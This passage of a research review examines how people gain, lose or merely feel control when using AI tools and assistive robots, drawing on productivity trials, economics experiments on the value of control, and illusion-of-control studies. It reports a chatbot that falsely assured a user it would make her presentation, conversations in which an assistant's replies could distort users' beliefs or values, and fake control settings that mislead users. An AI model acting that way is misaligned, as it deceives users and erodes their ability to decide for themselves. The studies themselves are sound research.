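In everyday work, people usually rely on their own impression of how well they have done, which participants in these coding experiments did not have to do. A trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, showed how wrong that impression can be. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one.

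The programmers' tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. Before they began, they expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. A job that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but a programmer who believed AI had cut the time by 20 per cent would have thought the same job needed about 89 minutes without it.

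The programmers recorded their own time on each task, and screen recordings supported these records. They could therefore report how long they had worked, but they misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe. Months of experience hardly changed their initial expectations. Economists and machine-learning experts who only read about the trial made even larger errors, predicting time savings of 39 and 38 per cent respectively, so the feeling of using the tools can't be the only source of the error.

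Reduced effort may have contributed, since people who find work less tiring could conclude that it was also quicker. Users may also not count the time they spend checking. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a study in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying Copilot's suggestions. It also cites one in which most participants preferred Copilot, although it didn't make them faster or more successful.

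The slowdown result is out of date. METR (2026) ran a second trial with newer tools, starting in August 2025. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for programmers who had been in the first trial, and 4 per cent less for new recruits. Both estimates were compatible with anything from a large saving to a small slowdown. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because 30 to 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. Some programmers also did other work while an agent was running, which made their time hard to record.

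People's estimates of the benefit have meanwhile grown. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated a smaller gain in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had published work that the researchers could check, and both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

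People tend to rate their agency higher when they think they did well. A programmer who wrongly believes that an AI agent has made her faster may therefore also feel more in control of her work. She could report both benefits on a questionnaire even if timing her work showed no gain in speed.

### Feeling more able to run one's life

People can feel little control over a chatbot's answers and still feel that it has given them more control over their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this wider sense of agency through diaries, interviews and home visits with 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The participants most often reported a greater ability to shape their lives. A flight attendant used AI to become a DJ. Another participant said it had helped her fix her emails and meetings,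 and credited it with better pay and more respect from male colleagues.

Mistakes rarely put these users off. One woman had a chatbot's assurance that it would make her presentation for investors, but it failed ten hours before the meeting. She wrote the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she said had helped her leave a religious cult. In the study of people with spinal cord injuries, by contrast, satisfaction with an autonomous robot depended heavily on its mistakes. A chatbot's mistakes may be easier to forgive because the user can usually discard a bad answer and ask again.

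Many of the same people worried about becoming dependent. One man caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head. Few felt more able to influence institutions or society. Beacock and colleagues recruited only people who used AI every day, so they would have missed anyone who had felt weakened by it and stopped using it. They also warn that feeling more capable may not bring real power or lasting ability.

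Research on actual conversations gives that warning some support. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving program to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

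In one pattern, users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, apparently sent its messages almost word for word, and came straight back for the next one. Some who had sent AI-written messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones.

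Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's immediate preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, or that people may really want to defer. Users may also rate conversations about relationships more highly than conversations about spreadsheets, whatever the assistant says. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what someone did next.

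Both studies can be right, because a person may gain confidence from a chatbot while leaving more decisions to it. The people most at risk may even report the largest gains. Beacock and colleagues found that people with the least stable lives used AI for the most sensitive matters and felt most empowered by it. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for disempowerment in conversations that showed signs of vulnerability or similar conditions. Having an unstable life probably overlaps with showing vulnerability in a conversation, though the two are not the same.

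### When people hand over control

Experienced programmers let agents write much of their code but still make the decisions themselves. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) draws on observations of 13 professionals and a survey of 99. These programmers used agents for simple, repetitive work and gave them only a few tasks at a time. They did not always read the code, but they planned and supervised the work because they cared about its quality. They wrote core business logic and handled complex tasks themselves. Agents have since become much better at complex work, so these programmers may now delegate more.

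People can want to supervise an agent and still refuse to work without one, as METR's second trial showed. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because it had an AI model guess the salaries. The figure also reflects how much people value the help, and is little evidence of how much control they would give up to get it.

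People seem willing to give up control when the work is tedious and they don't see the product as an expression of themselves. The students with coding agents were building a game to someone else's design, for extra credit. People seem to want to keep control when they will be held responsible for the quality, or when the work is meant to express their own ideas and voice. The woman with the broken wheelchair may be glad to have a model write to the repair company but want to write to a bereaved friend herself. These experiments mostly assigned people a tool and asked how they felt, so this account of what people would choose is partly guesswork.

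Some people give up control without wanting to. Several students in *Is This Code Mine?* blamed the deadline and the required size of the project, which one student put at 100 thousand lines. That student had spent little time reviewing the agent's code and felt that the project "was slipping out of my control". The median student spent eight hours on the assignment, and reading 100 thousand lines in that time would have meant reading more than three lines per second.

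## Whether people value control for its own sake

Some robot users refused help that would have made them faster, and a man with quadriplegia ranked steering for himself first even in a simulation where help raised his success rate. To conclude that these people value control for its own sake, we would have to know that they expected a worse result without the help and had no other reason to refuse it.

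There are at least seven other possible reasons. Each predicts that something different would change the person's choice.

| Why she keeps control | What would change her choice |
|---|---|
| She distrusts the machine | Convincing evidence of how often it succeeds |
| She expects errors she couldn't correct | A way to stop or undo what it does |
| She overrates her own performance | Accurate feedback on her results |
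| She enjoys the challenge | A task she finds dull |
| She wants to keep a skill | A task she will never do again |
| She wants privacy | A machine that records nothing |
| She stays with the setting she was given | A different starting setting |
| She values control itself | Only a high enough price |

Several of these can apply to the same person. The studies of robot arms rarely separate them because the amount of control usually changes along with the success rate, the effort and the chance to correct mistakes.

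### Putting a price on control

Economists try to isolate the value of control by offering people the same prize whether they keep control or give it up. They measure how much in expected earnings people will sacrifice to keep control, and call this amount the control premium.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let people bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different question. Suppose a correct answer pays 20 dollars, and a participant thinks she is 60 per cent likely to be right and her partner 70 per cent. Betting on herself is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12 dollars on average and betting on him is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14 dollars, so she gives up an average of 2 dollars if she bets on herself. Overconfidence can't explain this choice, because the calculation uses her own estimates, however inflated they are.

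Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) describe the procedure in an earlier version of the paper. Participants looked at each puzzle for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they or their partner would solve it, and they were paid in a way that rewarded honest estimates. They then chose between ten pairs of bets, seeing their estimates but not the puzzles. They later answered all ten of their own questions regardless of their bets, so a liking for puzzles or a wish to practise can hardly explain why they bet on themselves.

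In the published article, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of choices, given their beliefs. Participants actually did so in 64.9 per cent, and the average participant gave up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings. The gap was smaller in the 2012 version, where participants bet on themselves in 59.9 per cent of choices, compared with 56.3 per cent if they had cared only about money. A separate group in that version saw the puzzles but did not estimate probabilities, and they bet on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time. People may give up more money for control when they have not first estimated the probabilities, although the difference between the groups was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

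Most people would pay only a little. When the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8 per cent of the time, against the 53.8 per cent that their beliefs would justify. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, they almost always took the better bet. People also differed a good deal. The researchers found a consistent rule for 69 participants, and on their more cautious count 18 paid for control, 6 paid to avoid it and 45 did neither. On a looser count, 45 paid for control, mainly because many bet on themselves when the odds were equal.

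People also know their own abilities better than a stranger's, so a dislike of vague odds could look like a wish for control. To test this, the researchers told some participants how confident the partner was, how he had scored on an earlier quiz and how many people had previously solved his puzzle. They conclude that the premium does not depend on vague odds, but the evidence is mixed. In the best-informed group, people bet on themselves only 0.4 percentage points more often than their beliefs would justify, yet the average premium per person was higher than in the other groups.

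*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) uses a different method, in which people value the same outcomes with and without the right to decide. A participant can make a decision that affects her pay or hand it to someone else, and she states the lowest chance of success at which she would hand it over. At that chance, keeping the decision and giving it up should be equally attractive to her. Each option amounts to a lottery, and she later prices both lotteries with no decision attached. If she values the lottery from keeping the decision at 10 dollars and the one from giving it up at 12, making the decision herself must have been worth the 2-dollar difference. Her attitude to risk can't explain the gap, since it affects both prices.

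Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them. But whenever a participant gave up that right, someone else gained it. Some participants may therefore have valued it because they minded being subject to another person's choice, rather than because they wanted to choose.

### Refusing a better algorithm

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, studied delegation to a computer instead of another person. They analysed data from 50 people, who first spent 120 trials choosing between pairs of coloured shapes to win 10 pounds or avoid losing 10 pounds. The winning shape was random, so people were right half the time whatever they did. In the next 120 trials, they could leave the choice to an algorithm whose stated success rate and fee changed from trial to trial. Delegating was the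 better option on half of these trials, but people delegated on only about 29 per cent.

| | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the choice when delegating was better | 47% | 48% |
| Delegated when keeping the choice was better | 5% | 5% |
| Control premium | £3.15 | £4.18 |
| Control premium, allowing for overconfidence | £2.50 | £3.53 |

The first premium means that the algorithm had to offer £8.15 on average before people were as likely to delegate as to choose for themselves, although their own choice was worth £5. The cost over the whole experiment was lower, at about 70 pence per trial, because many offers were clearly good or clearly bad. The true premium may be slightly higher than reported, because people paid the fee only when the algorithm was right, but the researchers' formula subtracts it in full. An algorithm that is right 90 per cent of the time and charges £5 is worth 0.9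 × (10 − 5) = £4.50, not the reported £4.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that people value choice itself and knowingly pay for it. Their design rules out several other explanations. Participants had no skill to maintain and no privacy to protect, and there was no default setting. They guessed that they were right 57 per cent of the time, but the error in that guess is too small to explain how much they paid to choose for themselves.

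Distrust of the algorithm is harder to rule out. The researchers don't report asking people whether they believed its stated success rates, and someone who had just spent 120 trials failing to find a pattern might well doubt that any algorithm could be right 90 per cent of the time. People also estimated their own accuracy only once, at the end, but they saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate. A participant with a strong hunch about one pair could have kept that choice because she expected to win.

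The value of choosing also depends on what is at stake. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found similar premiums for gains and losses. But DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020), in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, found that having a choice made people more satisfied with gains but not with losses. Meemann, in *On the economic value of decision rights*, reports that the value people place on deciding varies with the size of the stakes, the risk and whether they face a gain or a loss. A premium measured with 10-pound bets therefore can't be applied to someone deciding whether a robot should handle her medicine.

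### A very small amount of control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that most participants who had not seen an algorithm's forecasts were willing to rely on it. Those who had seen it err often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. These findings point to distrust, because people who valued control above all should have resisted the algorithm whether or not they had seen it err.

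The same researchers then looked for a way to make people more willing to use algorithms. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), people predicted real students' rankings on a maths test, from 0 to 100, and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 points on average. In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32 per cent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. This rose to 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, and to 73 per cent when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

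A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 points | 68% |
| 5 points | 71% |
| 10 points | 71% |

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but don't much mind how little. This fits poorly with the explanation that people refuse help because they fear errors they can't correct. An adjustment of up to 2 points hardly helps when the model is typically off by 17.5, and people who were allowed one changed the forecasts by only 1.3 points on average. Perhaps they didn't work out how little the adjustment could help, and just having the option reassured them.

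The effect also does not depend on a special distrust of machines. In another experiment, allowing adjustments of up to 5 points raised the share of people who chose the model's forecasts from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent.

People who could adjust the model made smaller errors than those who could not, because more of them chose to use it. Some who refused the unadjustable model may have overestimated their own forecasting ability, so their refusals don't show how much accuracy they would give up for control.

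Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated the test online in a paper also called *Overcoming algorithm aversion*. They partly confirmed that letting people adjust the result helps, but had problems with reproducibility. Letting people choose which algorithm to train also made them more willing to use it, but letting them choose its inputs did not. Giving people both kinds of control worked no better than giving them one.

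### Delegating to AI

Newer experiments use AI systems that act, as well as ones that forecast. *Choose Your Agent* is the closest to the pattern at issue, in which people prefer control and do worse. In it, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each, and could ignore the help on any turn:

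- The Advisor proposed a move, which the player could accept or change.
- The Coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- The Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

When participants were asked which they would use again, 44 per cent chose the Advisor, 19 per cent the Delegate, 15 per cent the Coach and 21 per cent none of them. Yet only access to the Delegate seemed to raise a group's earnings. Human-only groups earned an average of 54 per cent of the most they could have earned, and the share was about 8 percentage points higher for groups with access to the Delegate.

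This does not show that people chose to give up gains for control. The instructions deliberately omitted that the AI traded better than people, so players didn't know what they might be giving up. They also may not have given up much. The group gain was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10), and the individual gain was small and not significant even before correction. Part of the benefit went to other players, who received better offers.

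Players' comments also suggest different motives. One who preferred the Advisor liked having "full control", while one who wanted no AI said "I don't trust AI bots". Another chose the Delegate because they preferred someone else to decide. The Delegate's lack of a veto gave players another reason to avoid it, since they could not stop a trade they feared was bad.

*Controllable Complementarity* (2025) comes closer to holding results fixed. 116 people played a game with an AI partner and earned a bonus for each dish they delivered. They could set the behaviour of one version of the partner, while another had fixed settings and a third had hidden ones. People usually chose the version they could control, even after a statistical adjustment for how well they had scored with each. But they also judged a partner they could control to be more predictable and more effective. They may have wanted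 control because it helped them foresee the partner's next move.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people were much more likely to hand over a decision when they believed the AI would get it right. People with more general trust in automation also delegated more. The link was weaker in a task of answering questions about images, where most people delegated anyway.

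False beliefs can also make people delegate too much. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that participants' predictions of what a generative AI would choose closely followed what they would have chosen themselves. A cautious investor who assumes that an AI is equally cautious might let it manage her savings and end up with risks she would have refused. The paper also shows theoretically that such a mistake can leave people worse off than if they had no AI. The experiment measured beliefs, not delegation, so it shows why people might delegate too much but not how often they do.

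A préference for control would lead people to delegate too little, whereas mistaken beliefs about a system can also lead them to delegate too much. A user may refuse a reliable system after seeing one error, then accept an unsuitable one because its answers sound like her own.

### From bets to robot arms and AI tools

The economic experiments make it likely that some people value control for its own sake, at least a little. But they tested a narrower kind of control than a robot user has. Participants decided whose answer would count or who would pick a shape, and did not steer anything. Their choice most resembles deciding which cup the robot arm should fetch, so we can infer little from it about how much someone would pay to guide the gripper to the cup herself.

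The size of the premium offers a rough check on the robot studies. Owens and colleagues' participants almost always gave up control when they thought the other bet was at least 20 percentage points more likely to win. On Zhou and colleagues' real robot arm, the best help raised the success rate by about twice that much, and nobody without a disability ranked unassisted steering first. The man with quadriplegia did, but he succeeded no more often with help. Both results are what we would expect if the premium is modest, although nobody knows whether people give up success in a task with cups for control at the same rate as they give up money.

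People seldom know the odds when they use AI tools. The economists told participants the probabilities or asked them for estimates, whereas programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Programmers may therefore be relying on a wrong estimate when they decide whether to turn an agent off.

Experiments on delegating to another person may also overstate how reluctant people are to delegate to a machine. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) suggests that people may delegate more readily to an AI than to a person because they have no relationship or social standing to protect.

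Keeping a skill and protecting privacy hardly matter in an hour-long task with coloured shapes, but they could matter a great deal to someone who uses an assistant every day. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed which tasks people would give to AI agents at work and at home, and asked about privacy concerns and willingness to pay for each task. Participants often said in their own words that they wanted the AI to do much of a task while they stayed involved, supervised it or made the final decision. This could mean that they value control for its own sake, or equally that they fear a mistake they cannot correct.

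### How an experiment could separate the explanations

An experiment would have to make the machine and the person equally reliable, make sure the person knew this, and then measure what she would give up to keep control. With a robot arm, each participant would first practise steering until her success rate settled at, for example, 70 per cent. The researchers would then make the software fail on 30 per cent of its reaches and match its speed to hers. After watching it long enough to see how often it failed, she would estimate its future success rate and her own. Those estimates would show any remaining distrust of the software or overconfidence in her own steering.

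She would then choose whether she or the software should make a reach that pays 20 dollars if it succeeds. The researchers would repeat the offer with the software's success rate set at different levels between 50 and 100 per cent, then carry out one of her choices, picked at random, so that she had a reason to answer honestly. If her own success rate were 70 per cent and she gave up steering only once the software reached 80 per cent, control would be worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 dollars to her. If she gave it up at 65 per cent, she would be giving up a dollar in expected winnings to avoid steering.

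The effort of steering could hide a liking for control. To correct for this, the researchers could give her an equally tiring joystick task to do while the software worked. They could also offer a middle option, in which she picks one of two identical cups and the software fetches it. If she paid as much for that as for steering, she would seem to care about the decision rather than the movement.

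Each rival explanation would need its own comparison. Researchers could give half the participants a stop button and lower the software's unaided success rate for that group, so that the button gave no overall advantage. If the premium disappeared in that group, it would mean people had mainly feared errors they couldn't stop. Starting some people with the software on and others with it off would show how much the default setting influenced their choices. Telling half the participants that they would never use the arm again would test whether people wanted control to keep up a skill, and promising to record nothing would test whether they wanted it for privacy. A repetitive version of the task would show how much of the premium came from enjoying the challenge.

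The participants should include people who need such an arm, and they should repeat the choices after several weeks of using it at home. By then the novelty of steering a robot would have worn off, and they would know how much a dropped cup matters to them.

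## Felt control without actual control

People who value control, even a little, should be happier with a device that seems to give them more of it. A designer can create that impression without giving them any more influence. In the moving-dot experiment, unannounced help made people feel more in control, and they also performed better. Expectations, advance notice and timing can raise felt control even when performance doesn't improve.

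### Choosing a lottery ticket

*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defined the illusion as expecting a higher chance of success than the facts warrant. Langer predicted that people would become overconfident in games of chance that shared features with games of skill, such as choice and competition. In her best-known study (described in Clark and Wohl, 2021), office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Twenty-seven people chose their ticket and 26 received one from the experimenter. Just before the draw, Langer offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen theirs wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

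Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people may ask a high price for a ticket without expecting it to win, because they picked a player they liked or fear the regret of selling a winning ticket they chose themselves. In 17 experiments with 10,825 people, the researchers found little sign that choosing makes people more optimistic. In one, people who chose three numbers from one to six rated their chance of winning at 5.49 out of 9, and people who received three at random rated it at 5.45. In another, people staked about 21 of their 50 cents whether or not they had chosen their number.

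Some people believe from the start that one option is luckier, and they choose it if they can. They then rate their chances higher than people who received an option at random, even though choosing did not change their beliefs. Klusowski and colleagues tested this in their last experiment with three boxes, one of which held a dollar. In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 3,064 people. The table shows how many people thought the boxes had unequal chances of holding the dollar.

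| When people estimated the chances | Klusowski and colleagues | Monson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone selected a box | 24% | 20.7% |
| After receiving a box at random | 36% | 22.2% |
| After choosing a box | 19% | 22.0% |

Choosing a box did not make people more likely to hold this false belief in either experiment. Superstitious people were more likely to hold it, as Monson and colleagues found.

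Langer's result is therefore poor evidence that a meaningless choice creates an illusion of control. But these experiments measured people's beliefs about their chance of winning, and a person can feel that a decision was hers without thinking it improved her odds.

### Moving someone else's arms

Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman (2004), in *Vicarious Agency*, asked people directly about control. In their first experiment, 33 students each stood before a mirror in a smock, with their arms hidden at their sides. A helper stood behind them, out of sight, and put gloved arms through the sleeves. The helper followed 26 recorded instructions, such as to wave or make the OK sign. About half the students heard the instructions too, and the rest heard nothing.

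Students who heard the instructions rated their control over the arms at 3.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.05 for the others, though neither group could influence the arms. In a second experiment, students who heard the wrong instructions gave ratings no higher than those who heard nothing. In a third, hearing the right instructions three seconds too late didn't raise the ratings either. These results fit the inferential account's conditions of consistency and priority.

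The illusion was weak. Even the higher ratings were below the midpoint of the scale, so most people evidently didn't think they were moving the arms. In the third experiment, instructions timed as in the first two experiments produced an average rating of 2.02, compared with 1.82 without instructions. The effect was clear only when the researchers pooled several conditions, including one in which students copied the movements under the smock.

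In the same way, a robot arm that announced each turn might make its user feel slightly more in control. She would gain actual control only if she had time to object and the arm then did as she asked.

### Tapping before the user does

Timing has a much larger effect. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) had 12 people tap a target as soon as it appeared on a touchscreen. On each trial, an electric pulse to the arm made the ring finger tap between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. People then rated the tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

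When a stimulation pulse made a person's finger tap up to 80 milliseconds sooner than their usual reaction, their ratings of how much they felt they had made the tap averaged 5.13. When the tap came 160 milliseconds sooner, the ratings averaged 1.89. The pulse moved the finger in both cases, so people had no more influence over the tap when the pulse came later, even though they felt more strongly that they had made it. One participant described the stimulation and their own movement as merging.

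The claim in the paper's subtitle that the technique works "without compromising agency" is too strong. The average of 5.13 includes taps that were barely early. On the curve that Kasahara and colleagues fitted to the ratings, agency is only about half its full range when the tap comes 80 milliseconds early. In a second experiment, 12 other people also rated these taps lower than taps they made themselves while feeling a harmless tingle. When asked to relax and let the pulse produce the tap, they gave ratings that averaged 1.1, so the illusion required an intention to tap.

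That intention is easy to predict when the task is always to tap. Someone who changed her mind at the last moment would have tapped anyway. *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by detecting the electrical activity that begins in the muscle before the finger moves, and stimulating the muscle only then. Stimulation contracts a muscle faster than a person can, so people still reacted about 23 milliseconds sooner than without help. They also kept their sense of agency in a task where a green light meant press and a red one meant don't, whereas stimulation at a fixed time could not preserve it. The time saved is much less than 80 milliseconds, but the user decides whether to move.

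### Settings that do nothing

Vaccaro and colleagues reported in *The illusion of control* (2018) that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with control settings, whether or not the settings worked. One slider supposedly selected posts by popularity but actually shuffled them. It still raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect among 762 American adults who browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Participants had a working slider, a fake slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no setting. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on the same scale.

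One reason is that only 28 per cent of the people with the fake slider touched it. Using it raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8 to 12 per cent, which in turn slightly raised satisfaction. Just seeing a slider had no such effect, and the swap button did little. The best explanation, Hsu and colleagues conclude, is that people who expect a slider to improve their feed are more likely to use it and then believe it worked. However, people chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers didn't measure.

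The working slider did not make people feel more in control than the fake one did, so felt control is unsafe as the only design target. A company that judged the slider only by ratings of felt control could break it and never notice. If the company tested many versions of a product and kept whichever was rated highest, it could also, without meaning to deceive users, end up with controls that were well timed and reassuring but had no effect.

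### Control that people don't feel

People can also have control without feeling it. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Desantis and colleagues in which people showed a weaker implicit sense of agency over their own actions when they believed someone else had caused the result. Delay can have a similar effect, as it did in the moving-dot experiment.

People can also fail to notice that they have indirect control. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) had 24 people play a game steering a fast-moving ball into bubbles with the arrow keys. In the most automated version, the software did all the steering but used each key press to estimate which bubble the player wanted. Players could therefore redirect the ball by changing that estimate. Many concluded that they had no control, and ten described pressing keys more or less at random.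 They were only partly wrong, since players popped more bubbles in this version than in any other while giving little deliberate guidance.

A second experiment showed that people can keep some actual control even when the help works against them. Thirty passers-by used a joystick to line up a robot arm with one of two cups of sweets. The software supplied half of each movement (α = 0.5) but steered towards three points around the cups instead of the cups. People still grasped a cup in 35 per cent of their first 120 attempts.

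For the next four attempts, Aronson and Short adjusted the difficulty to each person's results. The 16 people who had succeeded at most once got a slower arm with α at 0.2, and then succeeded 95 per cent of the time. The five best got a faster arm with α at 0.8, and still succeeded half the time. Several people said they first steadied the gripper above a cup, so it needed little correction on the way down.

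No participant used the arm without the software, so we don't know how much the bad help worsened their performance. But the experiment shows that α is a poor measure of actual control. A user who can predict a machine's pull can correct for it, even if the machine supplies most of the movement.

### Measuring actual control

The simplest measure of actual control is the share of override attempts that take effect. If the woman with the robot arm tries to stop or redirect it 20 times, and 18 of those attempts work within half a second, the share is 90 per cent. Researchers should schedule some of the attempts themselves, because someone who no longer expects a stop button to work won't press it.

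Another measure is how much the outcome changes when the user's input changes and everything else stays the same. Researchers can replay one reach in simulation, first with pushes towards the cup and then with pushes towards the medicine bottle. Suppose the arm fetches the cup in 90 per cent of reaches when she steers towards it and in 10 per cent when she steers towards the bottle. Her input then changes the probability of getting the cup by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If another arm fetches the cup 90 per cent of the time either way, the difference is zero. Both arms would have a 90 per cent success rate in a test where she always wanted the cup.

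Empowerment, a quantity from information theory, takes all her possible actions into account. It is the maximum information that her actions can carry about later states:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here *s* is the present state, *A* is her action or series of actions, *S′* is the state that follows after a set number of steps, and *p(a)* is the probability with which she chooses each action. The mutual information *I* is

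I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know what she did, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know, both in bits. Because empowerment takes the maximum over *p(a)*, it measures what she could do, regardless of what she usually does.

Suppose she can push the joystick in four directions:

| Where the four pushes lead | Calculation | Empowerment |
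|---|---|---|
| Four different places | log₂ 4 − 0 | 2 bits |
| Two to the cup, two to the bottle | log₂ 2 − 0 | 1 bit |
| All to the cup | log₂ 1 − 0 | 0 bits |
| One of four places at random, whatever she does | log₂ 4 − log₂ 4 | 0 bits |

In the first row, she gets the maximum by choosing each direction a quarter of the time. The outcome then has 2 bits of uncertainty, and knowing which way she pushed removes all of it. In the second row, four actions lead to two outcomes, so she can determine only which of the two occurs. If unreliable software sends the arm to the wrong object 10 per cent of the time, her empowerment falls further, from 1 bit to about 0.53.

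Software that guides every movement to either the cup or the bottle could therefore halve her empowerment while making it easier to get a drink. The lost empowerment matters only if she ever wants something other than the cup or the bottle.

The result also depends on which outcomes researchers count. Hsu and colleagues' fake slider had seven positions, each showing a different part of a shuffled feed. This gave users log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, of empowerment over which posts appeared on the screen, but almost none over the posts' popularity, which they thought they were setting.

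### Assistance that increases empowerment

Some researchers have designed machines to increase the user's empowerment, meaning her influence over her surroundings, instead of inferring her goal. Yuqing Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) argued in *AvE* that this avoids the harm of a wrong guess, because a person with more influence can pursue whatever goal she has. Empowerment is hard to calculate for continuous movement, so they used a faster approximation and tested it with people controlling a simulated vehicle. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) extended the approach in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* to more complex settings, including a cooperative cooking game.

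Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their assistant writes the predictable part of a piece of code and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. The 18 participants in a study usually preferred it to another assistant.

Maximising empowerment has drawbacks. Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome equally, so the ability to drop the cup adds as much as the ability to drink from it. An arm that kept the cup and the bottle within reach might score higher than one that handed a thirsty woman her drink. Empowerment also includes options that she doesn't know about or can't work out how to use. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) found in simulations that an assistant maximising one person's empowerment could reduce someone else's. And a user with many options may still feel little control if the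 machine responds slowly.

### When an illusion is acceptable

Some illusions of control seem harmless. In CNN's *Illusion of control*, Langer argues that buttons that do nothing can still be useful because of their psychological effect. A pedestrian who presses a dead button waits no longer than she would have anyway. Hsu and colleagues compare this with medicine, citing a 2013 survey in which 76 per cent of people accepted placebo treatment if the doctor was certain it would help. About 21 per cent thought it was never acceptable.

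The main objection is that deceiving people disregards their right to decide for themselves and can destroy their trust. The American Medical Association's guidelines prohibit giving placebos without the patient's consent. False beliefs about control can also lead people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Hsu and colleagues cite a Facebook setting that supposedly limited data to friends, although the company still shared it with apps those friends used. Anyone who relied on that setting might have posted things they would otherwise have kept private.

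Hsu and colleagues think fake feed settings are ethical only in rare cases. For instance, a platform might ignore a request for more dieting videos from a user with an eating disorder, on the grounds that she would endorse this to protect her health. But the platform would be deciding what she would endorse, and it could openly refuse the request instead.

Illusions of control can also place responsibility on the wrong person. Vaccaro and colleagues found that users often blamed themselves when a feed didn't match their expectations, even if the setting worked at random. This does little harm when the result is a dull feed. But a woman whose robot arm had a fake stop button might blame herself for scalding a visitor, and the manufacturer might blame her too. Limerick and colleagues raise a related problem with self-driving cars, whose designers want drivers to feel in control of the journey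 and responsible for its safety while the car steers. Holding drivers responsible seems fair only if they can take over in time.

An illusion of control is easiest to defend when nothing depends on the false belief and the person wouldn't mind learning the truth. Crossing buttons that do nothing may meet both conditions, but assistive machines rarely will, because people decide which risks to take based on what they think they can stop. The benefit of the illusion may also be tiny, judging by the fake slider. Designers often have an honest alternative. Tanaka and colleagues' device waits for the user's own muscle to act, and a robot arm could signal its next movement and give the user time to refuse it.

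## How to evaluate assistive AI when success and felt control differ

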